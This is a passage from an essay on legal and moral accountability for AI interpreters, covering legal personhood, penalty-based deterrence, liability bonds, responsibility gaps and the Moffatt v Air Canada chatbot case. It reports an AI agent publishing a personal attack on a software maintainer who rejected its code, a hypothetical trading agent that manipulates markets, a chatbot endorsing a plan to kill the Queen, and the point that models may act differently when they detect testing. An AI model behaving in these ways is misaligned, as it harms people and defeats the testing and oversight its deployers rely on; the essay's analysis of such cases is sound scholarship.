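Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, interpret the precedents differently. On their account, suing a thing allows a court to decide who gets it when the owner is absent or unknown, and nobody in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) supposed that the casks had done anything. Where a river has legal personhood, as with New Zealand's Whanganui, which Leibo and colleagues also cite, the legal person is an organisation rather than the river itself. The organisation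 exists in relation to a group of people and has rights and duties concerning the river. If that is correct, a ship is sued as property from which a claim can be paid, and any explanation to the court comes from the people who defend it.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can also end them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist whether or not the law recognises them. They call this recognition "legal identity", the United Nations' term for the status that people normally get through birth registration. In most countries, legal identity automatically brings basic rights, including life, due process and freedom from slavery.

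They regard the two categories as mutually exclusive. They also argue that treating every future AI system as an object would make the law incoherent, for instance when people try to marry their robots or leave them an inheritance. But they accept that today's liability cases may be manageable without any change of status.

The choice between these statuses would affect who answers to a tribunal. A legislature could create a fictional person around the agency's system, with duties, a bank account and a human board, and the tribunal would then question the board. Legal identity would make the system itself the party to the case. However, the agency could presumably no longer own the system, and might need a hearing before switching it off or retraining it. The status closest to direct accountability would therefore take away the quickest remedies for a bad reading.

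### Deterring something that feels nothing

Whatever an AI's legal status, penalties can deter it only if it responds to them. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, argue that it can do so without feeling anything. Their example is an AI trading agent whose only goal is profit and which discovers that manipulating the market is profitable. It might place large orders that it plans to cancel (spoofing). No human intended or foresaw this, and the agent cannot respond to moral reasons, so nobody deserves punishment. But the agent has a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. Nerantzi and Sartor think the economist's model of a perfectly rational criminal, which critics have long called unrealistic for humans, describes this agent well.

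In their example, manipulation earns the agent 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because detection costs 2 units of reputation. The chance of detection is 20%, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6. Honest trading earns 2, so the agent manipulates the market. A penalty of 100 units on detection changes the expected result of manipulation to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 92 = −10.4, and the agent trades honestly. For the penalty to work, the agent only has to count it as a loss. Any penalty above 38 would be enough, since 9.6 − 0.2 × 38 = 2.

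This is a good reply to the claim that an agent without guilt cannot be deterred, but it works only if somebody has put the penalty into the agent's scoring. Nerantzi and Sartor accept this, and would require deployers to maintain such a mechanism. They also expect that users might have to pay civil sanctions, whether or not they were at fault. According to a project on AI crime at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, AI agents can likewise be deterred, but only humans can be punished, either for failing to build in the mechanism or for delegating carelessly. On both accounts, sensitivity to penalties is something like a safety feature, and people are held accountable for leaving it out.

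Nerantzi and Sartor also conceded in 2024 that agents of this kind were still rare and mostly in laboratories. AI agents that pursue goals are now common, but many are language models, which generate text without using an explicit formula for profit and loss. Telling such a model about a fine may or may not change what it does.

Interpretation raises a further difficulty, because most misreadings are mistakes and nobody can deter a mistake directly. A penalty could still make a system more cautious. Suppose the agency's system loses 100 points when a decision is reversed on appeal and 5 points when it refers a hard case to a caseworker. It will refer a case whenever it estimates the chance of reversal at above 5%. But a reversal requires an appeal. If only 4% of claimants in Mrs Hale's position would appeal, even a refusal that is certain to lose on appeal has an expected penalty of 4 points.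 That is less than the penalty for referral, so the system will refuse, and it will end up strictest with the people least able to complain.

Nerantzi and Sartor compare their agent to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of the consequences he may face. That attitude may be enough to keep a trading agent from spoofing, but it is a bad quality in an interpreter, since most of its readings will never reach a court. They also describe an agent that treats legal rules as fixed constraints, but an interpreter has to work out what a rule means before it can obey it.

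Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether punishing an AI could deter people rather than the AI itself. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week and bought random items online, including Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the software and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Abbott and Sarch think that AI as currently designed will not respond to punishment, but that its developers, owners and users will, because they have a reason to build and use a valuable system carefully if a court can destroy it.

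They also think that convicting an AI could have value as a public condemnation, even if nothing done to the AI afterwards would count as punishment. A case Krook discusses shows why a victim might want such a condemnation. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was very wise. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him in that way would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the judge reached no conclusion about the AI's culpability.

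One objection is that the penalty falls on an owner who may have done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch reply that punishment often hurts innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and that courts can limit the damage by ordering a system reprogrammed instead of destroyed. The reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with their argument for deterrence, which depends on the owner losing something.

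Abbott and Sarch make this case but then reject it. Convicting an AI would require giving it legal personality, and although this could consist only of duties, they fear that rights would follow. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1933 that companies with too many rights might come to dominate the state, and the Supreme Court has since extended companies' rights to political spending and to claims of religious belief. Abbott and Sarch conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

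### A million-dollar bond

Making the AI itself civilly liable would require money set aside to pay damages. Leibo and colleagues borrow the Roman legal device of the *peculium*, a separate fund with which a slave could do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The digital equivalent would be money in escrow or an insurance policy that an AI agent must have before it can operate.

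Suppose a software company sets up an AI interpreter with a $1 million bond and sells its readings of supply contracts. The system reads 10,000 contracts, each for a different client, and gets 2% of them wrong. Each error costs the client $20,000, so 200 clients lose $4 million in total. If they share the bond equally, each gets $5,000. If the bond pays claims in the order clients file them, the first 50 clients recover everything and the other 150 recover nothing.

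If the rules limit liability to the bond, as they once did to the *peculium*, the clients bear the other $3 million. Otherwise the software company pays, provided it has the money. An insurer pays if somebody bought enough cover, but the expected loss is $400 per contract (2% of $20,000), so the premium will be at least that much and will probably be added to the price.

A cap also gives the company less reason to be careful. If a second check cost $150 per contract and halved the error rate, the company would spend $1.5 million to prevent $2 million of losses. That is worth doing if the company has to pay for all the losses. With liability capped at $1 million, it loses the whole bond either way, because even the reduced losses come to $2 million. It would therefore save $1.5 million by skipping the check. This is why critics worry that personhood for AI would shield owners from liability.

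The cap weakens deterrence of the AI in the same way. Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent trades honestly only if detection costs it more than 38 units. If its fund holds 30, manipulation has an expected value of 9.6 − 0.2 × 30 = 3.6, which is still more than the 2 it expects from honest trading.

A regulator could require a larger bond that grows with the number of contracts. Four million dollars would cover the expected loss here, but it might not be enough in a bad year, because a system that misreads one standard clause will tend to misread it in every contract that contains it. A court could also hold the owner liable for losses the fund doesn't cover. Abbott and Sarch point out that American courts already do this when people abuse thinly funded companies to avoid liability.

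Once the owner or an insurer has to cover the shortfall, however, the AI's separate status adds little. Its main advantage is that injured clients can collect something quickly without proving which human was at fault. A legislature could give them the same advantage by requiring the software company to post the bond in its own name.

### Picking a model that already reads well

Penalties make most sense for an agent that would not otherwise do what its principal wants. Political scientists have another account of how voters control politicians, which relies much less on penalties. James Fearon argued in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) that voters may use elections mainly to choose good types, competent people who share their aims and would act well unobserved. The threat of removal would be the only way to influence politicians if they were all alike, but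 because they differ, voters treat a bad record as evidence of what someone is like and replace that person with someone more promising.

Jane Mansbridge developed this into a general account in *A "Selection Model" of Political Representation* (2009). She argued that when voters can find candidates who already share their goals, it makes sense to put more effort into choosing well and less into monitoring and threats. Voters can still remove a representative if the choice turns out badly.

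This argument for making an AI answerable requires less of the AI than any other, since the AI does not need to fear anything, own anything or be a person. An agency could test five models on the same thousand old cases with known right answers, which no committee could do with five candidates for a judgeship. A model with a 2% error rate would make about 20 mistakes, and one with a 1% rate about 10. The agency could then keep the chosen version unchanged and replace it if its readings were unsatisfactory.

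The test results apply only to the version tested, and only if it handles real cases the same way. A model that detects a test may behave differently in real cases. The choice of models is also limited, because a few developers supply most of the leading ones. If none of them offers a well-disposed interpreter, selection cannot produce one.

A bigger problem is that the agency, not Mrs Hale, selects the AI model. An agency that is short of money may well prefer a model that reads benefit rules strictly, and by its own standards it will have chosen well. There is also no known correct reading of "live alone" against which to score the models. An official who compares their readings of the phrase and picks a strict model has in effect picked the strict reading. The selection model can therefore explain why the agency trusts its system, but that official would have to explain the choice to Mrs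 Hale.

### Where the law stands

Alexander and colleagues report that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. Some legislatures have barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather.

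A 2017 report for the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. In 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI liability stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

Laws like Utah's prevent an AI from being a defendant or owning the bond that pays its victims. A legislature can still require the owner to post a bond, register each version of the system and preserve it for testing. Even with all of those protections, a claimant in Salt Lake City would have to sue the agency or the software company.

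## The view that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed

A court can make an agency or a software company pay without deciding that anyone there did wrong. Some philosophers think that is sometimes all a court could do, because when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody, human or artificial, whom it would be fair to blame. They call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, describes it as a mismatch between our strong feeling that somebody should bear responsibility for a harm and the leading theories of moral responsibility, which do not assign enough of it to anyone. Danaher's retribution gap is a related problem about punishment.

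### Matthias's argument

The argument about machines goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary devices. An operating manual describes what a device will do, which transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the user. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

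Learning machines upset this arrangement because they change the rules they follow while they are running. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does in that situation.
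4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias wrote mainly about the people behind the machine. Vallor and Vierkant, among others, give reasons to think that the machine itself is not responsible. Anyone who expects a future AI to meet List's conditions for responsibility would reject that conclusion.

Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower but leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since delivery. In another example, a Mars rover learns from video images which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gained on Mars.

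Matthias also explained why engineers cannot directly inspect what a neural network has learned. Older expert systems stored their knowledge as explicit rules, which an engineer could read and correct. A neural network spreads its knowledge across many numerical weights, so engineers have to infer it from how the network behaves. And a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they are part of its design rather than a defect.

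He thought that society could not realistically give up such machines. Robert Sparrow, who later wrote *The Testimony Gap* with Flenady, extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Da Silva reports that Sparrow, by contrast, called for a ban on these weapons, partly to avoid responsibility gaps. Mrs Hale's agency could also decide benefit claims without a learning machine, as agencies did for decades, so a responsibility gap would be a reason not to use one.

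In 2021 Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps, which look like this in the agency:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone to blame for the harm | Everyone involved in a wrongful refusal took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to reflect on and explain what they and others did | The caseworker cannot say why she refused the claim |
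| Public accountability | Reasons that citizens can get from officials | Mrs Hale cannot find out why the agency refused her |
| Active responsibility | People's grasp of how their own actions relate to the machine's | An engineer never considers that an update could stop somebody's supplement |

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Da Silva thinks that grouping the culpability gap with the other three risks confusion, because they may need different solutions. If the agency explained its decisions better, it would narrow the public accountability gap, but there might still be nobody to blame. An agency could even give a full account of a bad decision, answer every question and correct the decision when nobody was culpable.

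### What the agency could foresee

Mrs Hale's case probably has no culpability gap. Da Silva describes a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists only if a very limited agent did something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. If a caseworker had chosen the strict reading of "live alone" herself, her choice would have been defensible and nobody would have blamed her. The agency owes Mrs Hale an explanation, but there is nobody for her to blame.

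Suppose the same system makes a worse misreading and refuses Mr Ortiz, a widower, because his late wife's name is still on the lease and it counts her as a second adult with a home there. A caseworker who did this unaided would have been careless. But the system had passed its tests, and nobody at the agency or the software company had thought about leases that still name a dead spouse.

Matthias's premise about control applies less well to this system than to the lift. The agency licensed a fixed version, so the software company cannot claim that the system changed after delivery. The developer trained it on examples instead of writing its rules, and so cannot predict everything it will do. But both companies and the agency can run it on thousands of old files before it decides a real one. How much they can foresee depends partly on how much they choose to test, and they cannot use ignorance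 as an excuse if they could easily have checked.

The problems an unclear rule will cause are also partly foreseeable. Any lawyer who reads "live alone" can tell that overnight visitors, lodgers and shared leases will cause disputes. The lawyer will not guess which odd readings a machine will produce, but should expect some.

Suppose the tests show that 1% of refusals rest on a clear misreading, and the agency issues 20,000 refusals a year. People who have seen the test results can foresee about 200 such refusals a year, even though nobody can foresee that Mr Ortiz's will be one of them. Those people can fairly be blamed for how they handled the risk, for example by buying the system, skipping a second check or making appeals difficult.

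Matthias partly anticipated this. He allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treated that as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait. He also discussed a program used to detect lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist. Its programmer made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias thought that if everyone knows these limits beforehand, the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm, and society has accepted a risk for a larger benefit.

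That seems right when people have handled the risk well. If caseworkers working alone would have misread 400 files, adopting the system was an improvement, and Mr Ortiz was unlucky under a reasonable policy. If they would have misread only 100, or a cheap check would have caught most of the system's 200 misreadings, the head of the agency may be to blame for Mr Ortiz's refusal without ever having heard of him. Because people can foresee that the system will misread some files, even if they can't foresee which ones, somebody can be blamed when the risk was managed badly. A responsibility gap remains when everybody managed it well, but those cases are much rarer than Matthias's argument suggests.

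He also dismissed the remedy of having an expert verify every diagnosis, because the cancer program was meant for places with no expert. The agency does have caseworkers, but someone who signs sixty drafts a day may not be verifying them.

### Who stands behind the statement

Unlike a lift, Mr Ortiz's letter makes a statement. It tells him that he does not live alone within the meaning of the statute. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that statements by chatbots create their own kind of responsibility gap. If a friend tells you that the bank opens on Sundays, she owes it to you in particular that this is true, and you can expect an apology or an excuse if it isn't. We expect the same when a chatbot tells us something, but the chatbot seems unable to owe anybody anything, and perhaps no human made the statement either.

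Most philosophers who have written about this treat the chatbot as a proxy through which a person or company speaks. Löhr accepts that account when someone buys chocolate through a voice assistant, since the shop owes the chocolate, but rejects it for a more advanced assistant that keeps learning from its user. If that assistant wrongly reports that the sun is shining, it makes little sense to resent the manufacturer, who sold a product that makes mistakes while it learns. Löhr also objects to calling the mistake a mere accident, as some philosophers do with driverless cars, because we can only describe these conversations with words like "state" and "promise", which imply that somebody is committed to something. We must therefore either widen our idea of responsibility to include such chatbots or conclude that they do not really speak. Löhr prefers to widen it, whereas Sparrow and Flenady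 conclude that machines assert nothing.

This view is more plausible for a chatty household assistant than for the agency's system, which does not learn from Mr Ortiz. The agency sends the letter under its own name to change his legal position, so the proxy account fits well. It would fit nearly as well if he had asked a chatbot on the agency's website about the lease, because the agency would have put the chatbot there for claimants to rely on. A gap in responsibility is more likely if he asks a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer never committed to explaining this statute to anyone.

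### Whether the gap is new, real or harmful

One reply to Matthias is that the AI responsibility gap is not new. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to the problem of many hands, which Bovens described in large organisations, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. Da Silva's survey supports the comparison, since many of its standard cases involve no AI. They include the 1987 ferry disaster in the English Channel, an example Da Silva takes from Philip Pettit, and committees whose members each voted against part of what the committee decided.

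Matthias accepted that blameless accidents are not new. In his first Mars rover example, a technician on Earth steers a rover that does not learn, using signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm. Matthias wrote that nobody is responsible and society shares the cost. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common. The reply does not answer that worry, but it does suggest that old remedies such as public inquiries and compensation funds may still work.

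Another reply is that the problem is real but is not a responsibility gap. Löhr counts a case as a gap only if nobody is responsible, not if someone is responsible but we do not know who. An inquiry into Mr Ortiz's refusal might find that a manager had dropped leases from the tests to meet a deadline. The manager would then have been to blame all along, and the difficulty would have been finding that out. Most failures in large projects are probably like this, because it is rare for everybody to have taken reasonable care. But we cannot assume by definition that someone is to blame, and sometimes an inquiry will find that everyone involved did their job properly.

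The philosopher Peter Königs is a prominent sceptic about responsibility gaps, but commentators disagree about what he holds. According to Da Silva, he thinks gaps are a "philosophical mirage", because the harm comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. Champagne (2025) instead reads him as accepting that autonomous robots sometimes create gaps but denying that this is a problem, and questions whether anyone can hold both views.

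One can hold both if a gap only means that nobody is to blame. Nobody should be blamed if nobody did wrong, as when a storm destroys a house after everyone took sensible precautions. Mr Ortiz's refusal differs from a storm because it came from a public body, and he can reasonably demand a correction, reasons and an apology from that body. None of these requires a culprit, but the gap is harmless only if somebody has the job of providing them.

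Da Silva reports that Danaher has gone further, arguing in 2022 that some gaps in responsibility are desirable. When every option will harm someone, people may do better to delegate the choice to a machine, which feels no anguish, than to bear the burden of making it themselves. That may be a kindness to a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, but it is a poor model for interpreting statutes, because voters should be able to hold someone responsible for choosing between a cheap supplement and a generous one.

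### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility for AI, not too little. He starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver takes every care but, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver does not deserve blame. But if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would show the parents contempt. They have a right to ask him what happened and how he was driving. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

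Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". People are answerable in this sense if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, whether or not they were at fault. He adapts the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver cannot bring the child back, but answering to the child's parents is part of the next best thing.

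Many people meet these conditions when an AI causes harm. The engineers who trained the agency's system, the testers who passed it, the managers who bought it and the caseworker who signed the letter all contributed to Mr Ortiz's refusal, and all had some duty to guard against wrongful refusals. Kiener agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that none of them is less responsible because others are responsible too. But it is impractical to make everyone answer, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few.

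Someone who shares Matthias's worry may object that the driver is blameless, so answerability leaves the culpability gap open. Kiener replies that if we had a fair and workable way to make people answer, it is unclear why we would still need blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. This is a good reply for legal interpretation, since claimants mostly want reasons and a correction. Matthias himself counted the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs as part of what we mean by responsibility.

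An answer can satisfy Kiener's conditions and still be of little use. If an engineer assured Mr Ortiz that she had done her best, he would learn nothing about the lease. Kiener's account is also less helpful to Mrs Hale, because a refusal based on a defensible reading may not be a harm that anyone had a duty to prevent. The agency owes her reasons because it used public power over her, whether or not it wronged her.

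The dilemma is less serious for a public agency than for the makers of a driverless car. As Bovens described, forums already choose whom to question by treating the organisation as the actor or by holding its minister responsible. Holding the minister responsible is not arbitrary or unjust, because the minister accepted an office that includes answering for other people's work.

In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener proposed that people could take responsibility by saying so, much as they give consent. He rejected the view that a military commander can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. As Da Silva explains Kiener's objection to such views, if the commander is already blameworthy, there was no gap, and if she is not, she cannot make herself so. According to Kiener, people can instead take on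 answerability, either before or after the harm.

Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener's later paper gives him a better response, because if many people are already answerable, a declaration need not create responsibility. One of them can volunteer, which gives the others permission to hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. The head of the agency could announce that she will answer for every reading the system produces, and Mr Ortiz would know whom to ask. This would help him only if she could also access the records and change the decision. The arrangement also depends on someone volunteering, so a legislature would do better to attach the duty to her office.

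Responsibility might also come from a person's connection to whoever or whatever did the harm. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes T. S. Goetze's 2022 idea of "moral entanglement" as a kind of vicarious responsibility, or responsibility for what another did. Parents who apologise for a child's behaviour often feel something similar, even if they could not have prevented it. Applied to AI, this would explain why the software company should not dismiss Mr Ortiz's refusal. But feeling bound to put something right does not make a person deserve blame for it, so the culpability gap would remain. It is also unclear how close the connection has to be, since the agency only licensed the model that the company's supplier trained.

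### An agent without a known operator

These replies assume that somebody can find the people involved. In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, rejected the change, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had a blog and accounts on GitHub and X under a human-sounding identity, and called itself "a scientific coding specialist". For over a week, nobody could identify its operator. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog.

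Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the incident to illustrate their broader claim that some arrangements of people, machines and institutions make accountability impossible. They searched a database for academic work on AI and unaccountability, and selected 15 papers from the 472 results and others they found by following citations. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project, with 13 technical specialists, seven legal specialists and seven people who study technology in its social setting. They sorted passages by the obstacle each described, which produced nine categories and 20 themes.

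The categories are responsibility spread over many people and firms, actors that nobody can sanction, unclear rules, opaque systems, machines without moral capacities, oversight that cannot keep pace, the shifting of blame, talk of AI as too complex to govern, and commercial pressure. Two themes came only from the interviews. One was that people who build AI often have no contact with the standards that apply to them. The other was the claim that AI cannot be sanctioned. An engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail".

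Nguyen and colleagues turned each theme into a question and answered the questions for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not find were people deferring to the machine's judgement, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and pressure for profit.

A qualitative study like this can reveal obstacles that theorists have missed, as the finding about standards shows, but it cannot establish how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues state that their counts of passages show how much material supports a theme, not how often the problem occurs. One researcher coded all the interviews, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. That is a reasonable way to develop categories, but another team might not have found the same 20.

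Interviews also cannot show that accountability is unachievable, because Nguyen and colleagues define the arrangements they are looking for as ones in which no available actor can fill the role. They also allow that arrangements can change. Existing measures, such as naming a person in charge, can remedy some conditions, and new rules would remedy most. They think only a few cannot be remedied, such as a machine's inability to feel remorse.

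The score of 17 sounds worse than it is, because some of the questions, such as whether the system is a legal person and whether it can understand or experience consequences, would get the same answer for almost any AI system today. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they picked an unusually autonomous system. Mrs Hale's agency would do better on several questions, since it has a head, a known supplier and a statute that specifies where claimants can appeal.

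OpenClaw's operator, by their own account, deployed the agent and could have prevented what it did. The main difficulty in that first week was finding the operator, and a registry like the one Leibo and colleagues propose might have identified them within hours. Matthias's argument would matter only if the operator, once found, claimed that nobody could have expected an attack. That excuse has some merit, because OpenClaw's default template includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". But an operator who lets such an agent publish without review takes an obvious risk, even if the particular result is a surprise.

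### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a mathematical argument that blame must sometimes run out. In their model, people and AI agents act together, and everyone involved, including the AI agents, can receive a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. They require a legitimate division of responsibility to satisfy four axioms:

1. *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
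2. *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops in which humans and AI agents influence one another. Each AI agent's autonomy is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how far the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop.

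Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can exceed 1 − *A*, so their *n* shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). When *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold they call the Accountability Horizon, this total is less than 1 and completeness fails. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

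In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility. That adds up to 0.9, so a tenth belongs to nobody. Audits cannot fix this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 simulated groups, but they note that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether real systems resemble it.

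The theorem doesn't apply to the agency's system, because the file goes to the system, the draft goes to the caseworker, and nothing goes back to the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga give a similar example of a government office whose officials review AI drafts, and conclude that it stays governable at any level of autonomy.

If the system adapted to the caseworker's corrections, the two would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 20% of its actions fell outside what she would approve and its beliefs were 90% independent of hers. Its autonomy would be 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, far below the threshold. To reach 0.56, it might need scores of 0.8 and 0.7, but an agency would surely cancel a system if its caseworkers would reject four out of five of its actions. However, this calculation allows the system to hold a share of the responsibility. If only humans can hold it, the caseworker can take at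 most 82%, which leaves 18% unassigned even at the lower level of autonomy.

Whether this applies to an AI interpreter depends on the axioms, and the foreseeability bound raises the same difficulty as Matthias's argument. Whoever builds the formal model decides what counts as a type of outcome. Almost nobody could foresee "a widower loses his supplement because of an old lease", but a caseworker can be nearly certain of "the system misreads the phrase for somebody this year". This is also a problem for the proof, which infers that a person can foresee little from how little she knows about an AI agent's beliefs. A known error rate and thousands of files are enough to make a misreading almost certain, however little she knows about those beliefs.

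Completeness assumes that responsibility is divided like a pie, a view that Kiener and Zimmerman reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But if two defendants are each fully liable, their shares do not add up to 1 as Completeness requires, and without that requirement the contradiction disappears.

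The axioms about causation and foresight are reasonable conditions for blame but too strict for accountability in Bovens's sense. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider giving one human overseer the minimum share and dividing the rest among others. They object that this would violate both axioms if the overseer had no influence on the outcome. Holding a minister responsible for a caseworker she has never met may well violate the foreseeability bound too, but parliaments do it anyway.

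## The view that developers and deployers should answer

Parliaments hold ministers responsible for caseworkers they have never met, and private law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them for it. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue the driver's employer, even if the employer trained him well and forbade speeding. The owner of a tiger is liable if it escapes and mauls someone, however good the fence was, and a drinks company is liable if a defective bottle explodes in a customer's hand.

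Such rules make sense because the employer profits from the deliveries, sets the schedule, can buy insurance, and is usually easier to find and better able to pay than the driver. Much the same is true of a company that develops an AI interpreter or an agency that deploys one. The law can therefore decide who must answer for a reading even where Matthias would find nobody to blame. These examples are about payment, but Mrs Hale also wants an explanation. A lawsuit can produce both if it reaches a hearing.

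### A chatbot's reading of a refund policy

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an airline chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about the airline's own policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about $1,630 for two flights and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused the claim, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

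Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

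The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The airline had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, which it did because Moffatt was a customer. It had to have carelessly made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found all five elements and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

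Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, although the airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used and he never established why the chatbot got the policy wrong. His reason was that the airline could not explain why its other page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one page against another. In practice, a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer may lose unless it brings evidence of the care it took. But an airline with records of thorough testing might have won, because the claim still depended on negligence.

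Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, seems right to call the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision is weak authority against legal personhood for AI, since Air Canada never explained its argument and a small-claims ruling binds no other court. It is better evidence of how easily an ordinary tribunal can make a deployer answer for its chatbot. Air Canada had to account for what the chatbot did, and its failure to do so counted against it.

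Moffatt's case was also easier than Mrs Hale's. Air Canada had written the policy and published the correct version, so nobody doubted that the chatbot had misread it. In Mrs Hale's case, the strict reading of "live alone" is defensible, so it would be hard to call it a misrepresentation. Mr Ortiz's refusal rests on a clear error, but he didn't spend money in reliance on it. He wants the agency to reverse the refusal, and he can ask for that on appeal without proving that anybody was careless.

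Wrong advice from a public body is harder to remedy. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder relied on outdated official advice about how much he could earn, and lost six months of disability benefits. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could not have the money, because Congress had not authorised the payment. An airline can honour a mistaken promise out of its own funds, but a federal agency usually can't. If a chatbot on the agency's website wrongly told Mrs Hale that she could take in a lodger and keep the supplement, she probably could not bring a claim like Moffatt's.

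### What a claimant has to prove

Claimants can also use the law of agency. In law, an agent is somebody with authority to create legal relations between a principal and outsiders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that a principal can grant this authority expressly, that a court can infer it from the agent's position, and that a principal can also be bound after leading an outsider to believe the agent has it. The claimant has to prove one of these. Principals usually reply that they had no such relationship with the agent or that the agent exceeded its authority.

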